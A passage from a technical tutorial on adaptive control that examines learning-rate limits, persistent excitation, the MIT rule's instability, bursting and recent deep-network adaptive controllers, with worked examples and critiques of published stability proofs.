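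As before, the error goes to zero but the gains may end up wrong. Let a = 3 and b = 1, so the ideal gains are −4 and 1. If the command stays at 1, the plant can rest at x = 1 with any gains that add up to −3, and learning stops there. Gains of −5 and 2 hold this command exactly but respond to the next one twice as fast as the reference model. With gains of −2 and −1, the plant obeys dx/dt = x − r, so any small deviation from x = 1 grows. A constant command lacks persistent excitation, which is the continuing variation needed to determine both gains.

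### Learning from stored data as well

One way round this is concurrent learning, which corrects the parameters against stored samples from when the command was changing, as well as against the current sample. Patil (2026) explains in *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* that in the standard design, the cancelled terms move "energy" between the tracking and parameter parts of V, but only the tracking part loses any. Concurrent learning makes the parameter part lose energy directly too.

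Suppose each stored sample i consists of a regressor φᵢ and the output that the ideal parameters would have given for it. The rate of change of the parameter error θ̃ = θ* − θ then gains the term −k_CL·Γ·G·θ̃, where Γ and k_CL set the speed and G is the sum of φᵢφᵢᵀ over the stored samples. If all eigenvalues of G are positive, every component of the parameter error decays, even while the current data do not vary.

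In the example, the regressor is the pair (x, r). Two samples from the constant command are both (1, 1), and G has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to errors that raise one gain and lower the other by the same amount, which cannot be detected from these data. If one sample is replaced with (0.5, 1), recorded while x was still rising, the eigenvalues become 3.17 and 0.08. The gains then converge to −4 and 1, although about 40 times more slowly in one direction than in the other.

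The stored samples must be accurate. Computing the ideal output usually requires the rate of change of x, which many sensors don't measure, so designers add an observer, a filter that estimates it. The samples must also still describe the plant. If an aircraft has burned half its fuel since the controller stored them, the old samples pull the gains towards values that suited the heavier aircraft.

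A leak also confines the parameters, as does a projection, which stops them from crossing a fixed limit. Patil points out that neither adds information about which values are right. A leak even introduces a bias, as the thermostat-like example with x stuck at 0.17 showed. The difference between confining the parameters and finding the right values matters more for deep networks, where the proofs rely heavily on both leaks and projections.

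### When every weight of a deep network adapts

So far the parameters have multiplied signals that the designer chose. Now suppose the plant is dx/dt = f(x) + u, where f is an unknown function, and the designer uses a deep network Φ(x, θ) to learn it. To follow a path x_d, the controller applies

u = dx_d/dt − k_e·e − Φ(x, θ), where e = x − x_d.

If the network matched f exactly, this would leave de/dt = −k_e·e and the error would die away. To handle a network that is still learning, the proof assumes that ideal weights θ* exist. These are the weights, among all those no larger than a chosen bound θ̄, that fit f best. Even they leave an approximation error ε(x), so that

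f(x) = Φ(x, θ*) + ε(x), with |ε(x)| ≤ ε̄.

The bound ε̄ holds only for x in a limited region, because a network that fits f well there may have large errors outside it. The proof therefore has to show that the state never leaves the region.

A further difficulty is that the weights sit inside nonlinear functions, so they have no ready-made regressor. The proof supplies one by a first-order expansion:

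Φ(x, θ*) − Φ(x, θ) = Φ′(x, θ)·θ̃ + R.

Here Φ′ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, which standard training software computes, and R is the remainder. A network with a single weight θ, output tanh(θ) and an ideal weight of 1 shows how accurate this approximation is at different distances from the ideal weight.

| Current weight | True difference in output | First-order term | Remainder R |
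|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.049 | −0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.299 | 0.393 | −0.094 |
| −2 | 1.726 | 0.212 | 1.514 |

Near the ideal weight, the remainder is tiny and shrinks roughly with the square of the weight error. From −2, the first-order term accounts for only an eighth of the difference.

The update rule is then

dθ/dt = Γ(Φ′ᵀe − σθ),

with a projection that keeps the weights below θ̄. It cancels the first-order term for all layers at once, just as γx² did for one gain. The rule cannot cancel the remainder, the approximation error or the bias from the leak. If z combines the tracking error and the weight error, what is left has the form

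dV/dt ≤ −(b₀ − ρ(|z|))·|z|² + b₁.

The feedback gain and the leak determine b₀. The approximation error and the leak's bias contribute to b₁, and ρ is an increasing function that comes from the remainder. V is certain to fall only when |z| is large enough for the first term to outweigh b₁ and small enough for ρ(|z|) to stay well below b₀. The result is ultimate boundedness for a restricted set of starting points. A system that starts inside one region ends up in a smaller one, but the proof does not cover systems that start further out.

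### Four recent designs

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 build on this argument. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Akbari, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer takes the last 20 measurements as input and adapts all its weights in flight, with no training beforehand. The plant includes random noise, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability.

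*LyLA-Therm* (Akbari, Patil and Dixon, 2025) presents an update rule for plants without random noise. The rule adds noise to the weight updates instead, so that the network explores weights the plain rule would never reach. The strength of the noise depends on a "temperature" that falls as tracking improves.

A neural ODE is a network that outputs the rate of change of the state, which a computer integrates to predict a path. Researchers normally train such networks offline by comparing predicted paths with recorded ones. Patil (2026), in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, shows that the gradient of the loss from this comparison also splits into a bounded remainder and a part that acts like a regressor on the weight error. The method built on this result, NODE-CL, learns from stored path segments, so it does not need an observer to estimate rates of change.

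Finally, Online Active Learning compresses each sensor reading into a few numbers, reconstructs the reading from them, and uses the reconstruction error to correct every layer. *Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, and the stability paper by Shen and colleagues introduced in the first section gives the proof.

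| Design | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LyAT | Controller can push every state variable directly and knows the effect; ideal weights exist; start is inside the certified region | With a stated probability, tracking and weight errors together stay within a stated radius | One quadrotor flight of 240 seconds; root-mean-square tracking error of 0.2175 m |
| LyLA-Therm | As for LyAT, but with noise only in the updates | Same form | Simulated system with five state variables; tracking error 20.0–20.7% lower than with noise-free updates |
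| NODE-CL | State and inputs stay bounded; effect of inputs is known; ideal weights exist; prediction window is short | Weight error ends in a bounded region | Four simulated control tasks; lowest median prediction error in three of them with noisy velocity readings |
| Online Active Learning | Strictly increasing activation functions; sensitivities that never vanish or change sign; damping; varied data | Claimed: prediction error and weight error both go to zero | None |

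Only the proofs for LyAT and LyLA-Therm cover the coupled system. In both, V contains the tracking error as well as the weight error, and part of the proof is showing that the state stays in the region where the network is reliable. NODE-CL assumes that another controller already keeps the state bounded, and its proof covers only the weights. That assumption is reasonable when an engineer is identifying a machine run by a trusted controller, but the proof does not cover the case where the learned model then takes over control.

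Online Active Learning has the same gap, though it is harder to see. Both papers describe learning in a closed loop with the physical world, for instance in a self-driving car. But the sensor readings enter the equations as given signals, and no equation describes how the network's predictions affect the car's actions and therefore its next sensor readings.

### Whether the certificates fit the experiments

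In the quadrotor test, the aircraft flew 5.7 laps of a figure of eight 15 metres long and 6 metres wide. The error peaked at about 1.5 metres near the start and was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 metres after 10 seconds. The transformer started with small random weights and learned during the flight, but it only sent velocity commands, capped at 1.8 metres a second, to a commercial autopilot that flew the aircraft. The paper reports no flight with learning switched off, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the transformer.

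Akbari and colleagues take the bounded error as validation of their theorem. This can be checked more closely using their published settings, which were a leak σ of 10⁻⁶, a feedback gain of 0.8, a weight bound θ̄ of 10 and a learning rate of 0.02. In the theorem, b₀ is the smaller of half the feedback gain and half the leak, which is 5 × 10⁻⁷ here. The leak's bias alone adds σθ̄²/2, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, to b₁. So b₁ is at least 100 times b₀, even with no noise and a perfect network.

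With this ratio, the paper's formula gives a certified radius of at least 100 for the combined tracking and weight errors, and at least 316 if the guarantee is to hold with 90% probability. The projection alone keeps the weight error below 20. The tracking error is about 0.2 metres, so a bound of 100 on it has no practical use.

The theorem also probably does not apply to this flight. Its gain condition requires ρ to be below 5 × 10⁻⁷ at a radius of 100 or more, which means that the remainder R must be smaller than 5 × 10⁻⁹ times the squared weight error. Even a function that only multiplies two weights has a remainder of up to half the squared weight error. A transformer multiplies the weights of successive layers, so it almost certainly violates the condition by a wide margin. The flight is still good evidence that the update rule can work on a real aircraft.

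Changing the leak would not fix this. Since b₀ is at most σ/2 and b₁ is at least σθ̄²/2, the ratio b₁/b₀ is at least θ̄² for any σ. A proof of this form therefore cannot certify a combined error smaller than the bound on the weights. The proof for LyLA-Therm contains the same two terms and has the same limitation.

Patil acknowledges that without sufficiently varied data, no update rule can locate the weights more precisely than the projection already does. For the paper's simplest method, which fits rates of change estimated by an observer, the basic bound on the weight error is more than twice θ̄, roughly what the projection ensures anyway. The bound shrinks if the data vary enough, so a useful guarantee depends on the data as much as on the update rule.

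The measured benefits of NODE-CL are clearer than its stability certificate. When velocity readings were noisy, the error of concurrent learning with an observer grew by up to eight times, and NODE-CL had the lowest median error in three of the four tasks. With clean readings, NODE-CL was the best method on the pendulum. On a cart balancing a pole and on a two-jointed arm, its error was within 1.6 times that of the best competing method using stored data. These figures measure prediction error, so they do not show how well a controller based on the model would perform.

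### Whether they scale to larger networks

An update rule of this kind is almost as easy to write down for a billion weights as for ten, since the software that trains ordinary networks also computes Φ′. The conditions for the proof are harder to meet in large networks. In LyLA-Therm, the controller has to offset the noise in every weight, using a term proportional to p + 1, where p is the number of weights. If the temperature is the squared tracking error, for example, this term acts as extra feedback on the error. Going from 1,000 weights to a million makes that feedback about 1,000 times stronger, unless the designer makes the noise that much weaker.

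The same term makes the simulation harder to interpret, because extra feedback reduces tracking error even if the network learns nothing from the noise. The 20% improvement in tracking is therefore weak evidence that exploration helped. A better test is how well the network learned f away from the path it followed. On that test, Akbari and colleagues found errors 6.6% to 11.3% lower than with noise-free updates, depending on the temperature law.

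The length of the prediction window also limits NODE-CL. The bounds contain the factor (e^(LT) − 1)/L, where T is the length of the window and L bounds how strongly the predicted rate of change depends on the state. If L is 10 per second, the factor is 0.17 for a window of a tenth of a second and about 2,200 for a window of one second. Longer windows reveal more about the plant's behaviour, but the bounds soon become too loose for the certificate to be useful.

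The LyAT transformer is small for its type. It has one encoder layer and one decoder layer, and the paper's formula gives about 40,000 weights for a state made up of the aircraft's three positions and three velocities. It still slowed the controller from its intended 50 commands a second to about 20. The proof assumes that the controller acts continuously, the same assumption that failed for the thermostat.

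Online Active Learning makes the boldest claims about scale. Shen and colleagues say that proofs for conventional adaptive systems can normally handle only a limited number of variables, and their design aims to remove this trade-off between model size and rigorous analysis. They argue that all layers of a deep network learn in the same way, so a proof for one layer extends to all of them. The stability paper supports this with an analogy to fluid and structural simulations, which handle huge systems by repeating one simple element.

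The shared structure makes the equations easier to write, but different weights can still give the same output. To rule this out, Shen and colleagues require strictly increasing activation functions, and sensitivities of the output to each layer's weights that are never zero and never change sign. The first condition excludes ReLU, a very common activation function that is flat for negative inputs. Even together, the conditions don't guarantee that different weights give different outputs.

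A network with two layers of one weight each shows this. Let its output be θ₁θ₂x, with both weights positive, x fixed at 1 and a target of 6. The activation function is the identity, which is strictly increasing. The output's sensitivities to θ₁ and θ₂ are θ₂ and θ₁, so both are positive. Each weight's input is a single non-zero number, so it also meets the paper's test for varied data. Yet 1 × 6, 2 × 3 and 1.5 × 4 all fit the target exactly, so the data don't determine which pair is the true weights.

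The paper's other remedy is damping, also called a leak. In the two-weight network with a learning rate of 1 and a leak of 0.1, the weights settle at a single point, where they are equal. But their product is 5.9, so the prediction is permanently wrong by 0.1. The stability paper predicts zero error because of an algebra mistake. Its update rule pulls the weights towards zero. When the paper rewrites the rule in terms of the distance from the ideal weights, θ*, it drops a constant equal to the leak times θ*, so the damping appears to pull the weights towards θ* instead. With that constant restored, the argument supports ultimate boundedness at best, as it does in the other deep-network designs.

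The claim that the prediction error never increases needs a similar qualification, because the architecture paper derives it by treating changes in the outside world as negligible compared with the learning. A system meant to adapt to a changing world will normally face changes that are not negligible. For example, if a sensor reading rises by 1 unit a second and learning reduces the error at a rate of 10 times its current size per second, an error that starts at zero grows towards 0.1 units and levels off.

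The versions of the design intended for large networks have even weaker support. They generate a separate error at each layer, so corrections don't have to travel back through the whole network. Shen and colleagues refer readers to the stability paper for the proof, but that paper's theorem covers an update rule driven by the error at the final output. Neither paper includes an experiment. The stability paper proposes tests on live sensor streams, including a test of whether natural data vary enough to meet its excitation condition.

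## Choosing how fast the system may learn

The proofs for the one-gain controller and the reference-model controller in the previous section hold at any learning rate, but they assume that the plant responds to the control at once, exactly as the model describes. Real plants lag, and then the learning rate can determine whether the coupled system is stable. The usual approach is timescale separation, in which learning is made much slower than the environment's own response so that an analyst can study the two in turn.

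### Freeze, settle, average

Suppose the parameters follow dθ/dt = γφe, where e is the error, φ the regressor and γ the learning rate. Åström (1989), in *Adaptive Control*, explains how averaging simplifies the analysis. The analyst first holds θ fixed and works out the motion that the environment settles into. The next step is to average the product φe along that motion, which gives a quantity that depends only on θ. The parameters then approximately follow

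dθ/dt = γ·avg(φe).

Averaging removes the environment's variables from the equations. In Åström's example, ten differential equations describe a four-parameter controller and a second-order plant, and averaging reduces them to four.

This use of a frozen analysis is legitimate under four conditions.

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The environment settles for every θ the learner may visit, at a known minimum rate | There is no settled motion to average |
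| The settled motion and the update rule change smoothly | The system can jump between states, or chatter without settling |
| The averaged motion leads to a safe equilibrium | The parameters drift the wrong way at any learning rate |
| Learning is slow compared with settling | Corrections arrive late and overshoot |

### The MIT rule

The MIT rule, the early gradient update for aircraft gains, shows what happens when the last condition fails. Test flights of MIT's system on the F-101A fighter began in summer 1961, according to lecture slides from Lund University's engineering faculty. In *Adaptive Control*, Bernhardsson and Åström call those years the "brave period", when engineers went from an idea to flight tests without analysis, and some of the tests ended in disaster.

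Take a plant with the transfer function 1/(s² + as + b), a gain kp and a constant command R. Its output y obeys

y″ + ay′ + by = kp·θ·R,

where θ is the gain to be learned. The reference model has the same lag and settles at km·R, so once it has settled the error is e = y − km·R. The gradient of e² is proportional to the model's output times e, so the MIT rule becomes

dθ/dt = −g·km·R·e,

with the remaining constants absorbed into the learning rate g.

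Averaging is easy here because the command is constant. With θ frozen, the plant settles at y = kp·R·θ/b. Substituting this into the rule gives

dθ/dt = −(g·km·kp·R²/b)·(θ − θ*), where θ* = b·km/kp.

According to this equation, θ converges to the right value for every positive g, and a larger g only makes it converge sooner.

The coupled system behaves differently. Differentiating the plant's equation once and inserting the update rule gives

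e‴ + ae″ + be′ + g·km·kp·R²·e = 0.

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test on the coefficients, every solution dies away if g·km·kp·R² is below ab, and the system is unstable if it is above. The gain θ accumulates the error, so its swings lag the error's by a quarter of a cycle. At a frequency of √b, the plant adds another quarter, so the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the error further in the direction it is already going. Each trip round the loop multiplies a swing at this frequency by g·km·kp·R²/(ab).

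With a = 2, b = 5 and g = km = kp = 1, the limit is R² = 10:

| Command R | Decay rate predicted by averaging | Behaviour of the coupled system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Error decays at a rate of 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Error decays at 0.5, with oscillation |
| 3 | 1.8 | Error decays at only 0.06, with oscillation |
| 4 | 3.2 | Oscillation grows at 0.26, nearly doubling every cycle |

With θ frozen, the plant's transients decay at rate 1. At R = 1, learning is five times slower than this decay, and averaging is accurate to within a tenth. At R = 4, learning would have to be three times faster than the decay, so the plant never comes close to settling.

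The setting g is the same in every row. The command R enters the rule twice, through the model's output and through the plant's response, so doubling it has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. A controller could therefore pass every test with gentle commands and fail during an emergency manoeuvre. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) lists the MIT rule's unpredictable failures among the reasons practitioners distrust adaptive control.

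One remedy is normalisation, which divides the update by a measure of the signal's size. If the divisor is 1 + (km·R)², the last coefficient in the example becomes R²/(1 + R²), which is always less than 1, so the system is stable for every constant command. The designer still needs an upper limit on kp, because a plant more than ten times as responsive as expected would become unstable at large commands.

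### When slower learning does not help

Åström compares the MIT rule, which multiplies the error by the model's output, with a stability-derived rule like those in the previous section, which multiplies the error by the command. If the model is exact and the plant is 1/(s + 1), the stability-derived rule is stable at any learning rate, but for some commands the MIT rule is stable only at low rates.

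Åström then adds to the plant a small lag that the model lacks, so that the plant becomes 16/((s + 1)(s + 16)). The command is a sine wave, and the correct gain is 1. At a frequency of 3.9, the gain settles at 1.059 under the MIT rule and at 21.5 under the stability-derived rule. At 4.1, it settles at 1.066 under the MIT rule, while the stability-derived rule is unstable.

The averaged equation explains the sudden change. For the stability-derived rule, the correction depends on the average of the command times the plant's output. This average is positive if the output lags the command by less than 90 degrees and negative if it lags by more. The lag is 89.3 degrees at a frequency of 3.9 and 90.7 degrees at 4.1. The MIT rule compares the plant's output with the model's output, which has most of the same lag. The plant's lag behind the model never reaches 90 degrees, so the corresponding average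 stays positive.

A smaller γ only slows the divergence, as with the traffic forecaster at c = 2. For a sine wave of height 1 at a frequency of 4.1, the error in the gain doubles about every 520 units of time with γ = 1 and about every 5,200 with γ = 0.1, so a short test would probably not reveal the divergence.

Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, prove a general version. They assume a plant that is stable when its parameters are frozen, a bounded periodic signal with persistent excitation, and a sufficiently small learning rate. Their proof subtracts from the plant's state the part that follows the parameters. The remainder no longer depends on the parameters, so the feedback loop becomes a one-way chain, and averaging can determine whether the parameters are stable on their own. With one parameter, the system is stable if an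 averaged correlation is positive; with several, it is stable if every eigenvalue of a matrix of these correlations is positive. If the correlation or any eigenvalue is negative, the parameters drift away however small the learning rate.

The result depends on the mix of frequencies in the signal. With the stability-derived rule, frequencies below 4 contribute positively in Åström's plant and those above 4 contribute negatively. A command that combines sine waves at frequencies 1 and 10 remains safe until the faster wave is about 3.5 times as large as the slower one. Kokotovic and colleagues therefore suggest filtering out the harmful frequencies before they reach the update rule.

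They also warn that the proof treats the signal as independent of the state and parameters, so it holds only near one nominal path. The clicks a recommender learns from depend on its own recommendations, so the theorem would cover only small departures from a known pattern of use.

### How slow is slow enough

A theorem that requires "sufficiently slow" learning is of little use to an engineer without a number. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, derive one for controllers that adjust a plant's input u by gradient descent on a cost. The plant must settle exponentially for every fixed input. The system then converges if the learning rate is below

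γ/(ζL).

Here γ measures how fast a Lyapunov function for the plant falls, ζ measures how strongly that function reacts to a change in the input, and L measures how wrong the gradient is before the plant has settled. The proof combines the cost and the plant's Lyapunov function into one function and shows that this function never increases. An engineer can often estimate γ and ζ by watching how quickly the plant settles with the learner switched off.

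The limit is safe but can be far stricter than necessary. For the plant dx/dt = −x + u and the cost ½(x − r)², all three constants are 1, so the limit is 1, although this loop is stable at any positive learning rate. Hauswirth and colleagues tested two random plants with 20 state variables each. One became unstable above about 10 times the limit and the other above about 290 times. At 200 times the limit, the second plant still converged, but much more slowly than the averaged analysis predicted. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) surveys the alternatives and reports that looser limits exist only for linear plants with convex costs.

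Some optimisers have no safe rate under this analysis. If the cost is |x|, its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at the target, so L is infinite and the controller keeps switching back and forth. Hauswirth and colleagues also rule out Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a popular way to speed up training, because its effective gain grows without limit. Both methods work well offline, where there is no plant to respond late.

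Timescale separation is sometimes unnecessary. In *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*, Bianchi and Dörfler (2024) prove stability at every learning rate if the plant and the learner affect each other weakly enough. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the rates at which each part's error would decay alone, and θ₁ and θ₂ the strengths of their effects on each other. The condition amounts to θ₁θ₂ < μ₁μ₂. The traffic forecaster meets it when drivers respond to each extra minute of forecast delay by raising or lowering the actual delay by less than a minute.

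The MIT rule cannot meet this condition. When the plant's output matches the model's, θ stops moving even if it is wrong, so μ₂ is zero. Adding a leak term, −σθ, would make μ₂ nonzero by pulling θ towards zero. In the example with R = 4, any σ above 1 restores stability, but with σ just above 1 the gain settles near 3.8 instead of 5 and the output is about 24% too low. Bianchi and Dörfler acknowledge the same trade-off, noting that enforcing their condition by regularisation makes the final result suboptimal.

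Analyses of learners that need no model of the plant still usually assume that the learner and the plant run at well-separated speeds. *On Persistently Resetting Learning Integrators* (2025) proves convergence for a cost that responds instantly, then extends the result to a real plant only as the gap between the two speeds grows.

Live data are also noisy. Two-timescale stochastic approximation extends the theory to noisy updates made in steps. At update n, the fast quantity moves with step size aₙ and the slow one with bₙ. The standard conditions are:

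- Σaₙ and Σbₙ are infinite, so neither quantity stops short of its target.
- Σaₙ² and Σbₙ² are finite, so the noise averages out.
- bₙ/aₙ goes to zero, so the slow quantity is almost constant while the fast one settles.

The step sizes aₙ = n^(−0.6) and bₙ = 1/n satisfy all three conditions. The ratio bₙ/aₙ falls from 0.06 at the thousandth update to 0.004 at the millionth. Both quantities converge if they stay bounded, the fast one settles whenever the slow one is held fixed, and the averaged slow equation also settles.

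In a deployed system, the environment usually sets the fast speed, and the designer chooses only the slow one. A learner whose steps keep shrinking also eventually stops responding to change, so a system that must keep up with its users needs a constant step size, which leaves some permanent error.

### The cost of learning too slowly

A small calculation shows both sides of the trade-off. Suppose the right parameter value drifts by v per step, and the learner moves a fraction η of the way towards a noisy measurement of it. The learner then lags by v/η on average, and noise with variance s² adds a variance of ηs²/(2 − η). With v = 0.01 and s = 1:

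| Learning rate η | Squared lag | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| 0.07 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.333 | 0.334 |

Learning seven times too slowly does more damage here than learning seven times too fast, even though nothing is unstable and the environment doesn't react to the learner.

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, tested both errors in a loop where the learner does change its own data. The plant is a simulated nonlinear oscillator that stands in for an exoskeleton joint:

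x′ = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + u + noise.

A conventional feedback controller stays on throughout, and a network with eight hidden units adds a correction. Lippi first trained the network on 150 samples of gentle motion with an amplitude of 0.3. At that amplitude the cubic term is at most about 0.004, so it barely shows in the data. The joint then had to follow a much larger motion.

In 100 trials, the frozen network diverged in 64. Lippi reports the mean squared tracking error for the other 36:

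| Controller | Mean tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.2037 |
| With frozen network | 0.1218 |
| With bounded online learning | 0.0044 |
| With learning too slow | 0.7096 |
| With learning too fast | 19.31 |

The 36 trials are the ones the frozen network survived, so 0.1218 overstates how well it performs. The table also doesn't show how the online learners did in the 64 harder trials, where they would have been most useful.

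The slow learner's mean error of 0.71 also needs care, because its variance is 14.0, which is very large for that mean. A single run with an error near 22.6 and 35 runs averaging about 0.08 would produce both numbers. An error of 22.6 is plausible because the simulated joint can reach 5 radians in either direction. If that is what happened, the slow learner usually did better than the frozen network but once failed to correct the joint in time. The fast learner was consistently bad. Its mean squared error of 19.31 corresponds to being about 4.4 radians off, so probably only the joint's stops limited the error.

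The comparison does not isolate learning speed either, because the bounded learner clips its gradients, scaling down any larger than 0.5, while the fast learner had a high rate and no clipping. Lippi calls clipping an empirical heuristic. It limits the largest single step but does not slow a run of small ones. Lippi proves convergence for learning rates below 2 divided by the loss's greatest curvature, but the proof evaluates the loss with the plant already settled, so it assumes the separation of timescales that the limit is meant to secure. In the traffic forecaster with c = −5, the same kind of calculation would allow any rate below 0.33, although the coupled system becomes unstable at 0.25.

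A classical model reference adaptive controller scored 0.0062 on the same plant. It has no term for the cubic stiffness, and the amplitude of the resulting motion was off by 2.5%. The adapting network scored 0.0044, a modest improvement, and Lippi gives no spread for the classical result. Most of the gain over the frozen network seems to come from adapting at a suitable speed, whether or not the controller uses a neural network.

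Learning speed therefore has a lower limit as well as an upper one. To find the upper limit, a designer can freeze the learner, measure how long the environment takes to settle, and test the coupled system with the largest signals it will meet. The lower limit depends on how fast the environment can drift. When testing a range of learning rates between these limits, the designer should count failed runs separately from the average error, since a good result on one measure can hide a bad result on the other. Bursting, an occasional violent transient explained in the next section, can still occur at a well-chosen speed.

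### Sudden faults

A fault can violate the first condition for averaging. If an aircraft loses part of a control surface and becomes unstable with its present gains, it has no settled motion to average. Kokotovic and colleagues say that slow adaptation is for following gradual changes in a stable plant, not for stabilising an unstable one.

The one-gain controller from the previous section, dx/dt = ax − kx with dk/dt = γx², gives an exact lower limit for this case. Suppose it is running with k = 4 when a fault raises a from 3 to 6, and the error at that moment is 0.1. The same calculation as before puts the peak error at

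√(0.1² + (6 − 4)²/γ).

The peak error is 20 with γ = 0.01, 2 with γ = 1 and 0.22 with γ = 100. If the system crashes when the error exceeds 1, γ must be at least 4.04 to avoid a crash.

Faster learning also ends with a higher gain, about 8.2 at a learning rate of γ = 100 and 16.2 at γ = 10,000. A controller that updates its output every 0.2 seconds can stabilise the damaged plant only with a gain between 6 and 11.2, so at some learning rate between those two, the final gain becomes too high. A worse fault or a slower controller narrows the range of stabilising gains until no learning rate is safe.

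The usual solution is to handle the emergency with a controller that doesn't need to learn. Åström describes robust control, which uses fixed gains that work for a range of plants, as an alternative to adaptation. Here a fixed gain of 8 stabilises both the healthy and the damaged plant, even with updates every 0.2 seconds, and a slow learner could then fine-tune the response.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend the same division for language models that supervise machines. The model sets targets, limits or gains every few seconds or minutes, and a fast controller with its own stability proof acts on them, keeping the last settings if a call fails. Du and Chan expect errors to stay within a bound that grows with the model's mistakes and with the time between calls, but they call this "a design template, not a theorem". The fast controller would have to stabilise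 the damaged plant on its own, because with the gain left at 4 the plant's error grows as e^(2t), or by a factor of about 22,000 in the five seconds before a supervisor might next respond.

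## How adaptive systems with sound proofs have failed

A controller with a correct stability proof can still fail if the real plant violates one of the proof's assumptions. Adaptive control has a long record of such failures. Anderson argues that confidence in the technology depends on explaining each failure and supplying a remedy.

### Too little variation in the data

Take the plant y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t), where a = 0.5 and b = 1. The controller doesn't know these values, so it keeps estimates â and b̂ and chooses the control that should bring the output to 1 at the next reading:

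u = (1 − ây)/b̂.

After each reading, the learner changes its estimates by the smallest amount that makes them fit that reading exactly. For a plant without noise, there is a short proof that under this rule the distance between the estimates and the true values never increases.

Holding the output at 1 takes a control of 0.5, so steady operation supplies the same pair of numbers over and over. Any estimates with â + 0.5b̂ = 1 fit them. The true values do, and so do 0.8 and 0.4. If the estimates stay fixed somewhere on this line, the loop multiplies any small error at each reading by

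a − b·â/b̂ = 1 − 1/b̂.

With b̂ held fixed, the loop is therefore stable only if b̂ is above 0.5. A lower value understates the effect of the control, so the controller overcorrects. For the coupled system, in which the update rule changes b̂, the same calculation gives a higher limit of 0.75.

Small disturbances can carry the estimates towards that limit. Suppose a disturbance of height 0.1 acts on the plant and repeats every 20 readings. Successive errors are then similar, and the update rule raises â and lowers b̂ as if the plant itself had caused the similarity. Averaging, the method of the previous section, predicts that b̂ takes about 2,000 readings to fall from 1 to 0.75. During that time the output stays within about 0.03 of its target.

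How severe the instability becomes depends on how far the estimates are past the limit when something disturbs the loop. The table starts from 0.8 and 0.4 with the output 1% too high, and there is no further disturbance.

| Reading | Output | â | b̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.65 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
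| 5 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

Engineers call this bursting. The swings supply the variation that the steady data lacked, so the estimates move close to the true values and the loop settles. Then the data become uninformative again and the drift can resume. The proof holds throughout, and the estimates get closer to the true values at every reading, even when the output misses its target by 65% and 82%.

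Tracking error stays small until the burst starts, so the variation in the data is the better thing to monitor. Let φ = (y, u) be the regressor. The data are persistently exciting if there is a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, over every T consecutive readings, all eigenvalues of the sum of φφᵀ are at least α. In steady operation the eigenvalues are 1.25T and 0 for every T, and the zero eigenvalue means the data are not persistently exciting.

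One remedy is to add excitation, which means varying the command on purpose. If the target alternates between 0.9 and 1.1, the smaller eigenvalue over two readings rises from zero to 0.064, but the output has an unwanted 10% wobble. A 1% wobble raises the eigenvalue to only 0.00064, because the information grows with the square of the disturbance. The designer has to accept either visible disruption or very slow learning along the poorly determined direction.

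A simpler repair is to stop updating whenever the smaller eigenvalue is near zero. This keeps the estimates from drifting, but also from following a change in the plant. Concurrent learning, covered earlier, lets updating continue.

### Behaviour that the model leaves out

The one-gain controller, dx/dt = ax − kx with dk/dt = γx², has no second estimate to trade off against the first. Its weak point is the assumption that the control acts at once. Let a = 3, and suppose the control signal passes through two actuator lags of 0.12 seconds each. With the gain fixed, the solutions have the form e^(st), where

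(s − 3)(0.12s + 1)² + k = 0.

Multiplying this out gives

0.0144s³ + 0.1968s² + 0.28s + (k − 3) = 0.

The Routh–Hurwitz test, which the previous section applied to the MIT rule, requires every coefficient to be positive, so k must exceed 3. It also requires the product of the two middle coefficients to exceed the product of the outer two:

0.1968 × 0.28 > 0.0144·(k − 3), or k < 6.83.

In the ideal plant, any gain above 3 was stable, and with γ = 16 the rule settled at a gain of 8. In the plant with lags, a gain of 8 produces an oscillation that doubles in amplitude about every 3.7 seconds. Because the rule can only raise the gain, the oscillation pushes it further above the stability limit and makes the instability worse, unlike bursting, which produces the data that end it. If each lag were a sixth of a second or longer, no fixed gain would stabilise the plant.

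The gain can pass 6.83 even if it doesn't overshoot during the initial learning. Suppose it has settled at 4, γ is 1, and vibration keeps the root-mean-square error at 0.1. The gain then rises by 0.01 per second and passes 6.83 in under five minutes.

In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) based a general criticism of adaptive control on this kind of weakness. Existing proofs assumed that the designer knew the order of the plant, roughly the number of lags in it. Real plants always have further fast lags, and real sensors always pick up disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues argued that the update rules of the time could not cope with either.

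The argument starts from the integral in the update rule. A gain changes at a rate equal to the error times a regressor. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency and phase, with amplitudes A and C, the product of the two waves changes the gain by an average of AC/2 per second for as long as they last. A bounded error can therefore produce an unbounded change in the gain. In the paper's terms, the update rule contains an operator with infinite gain.

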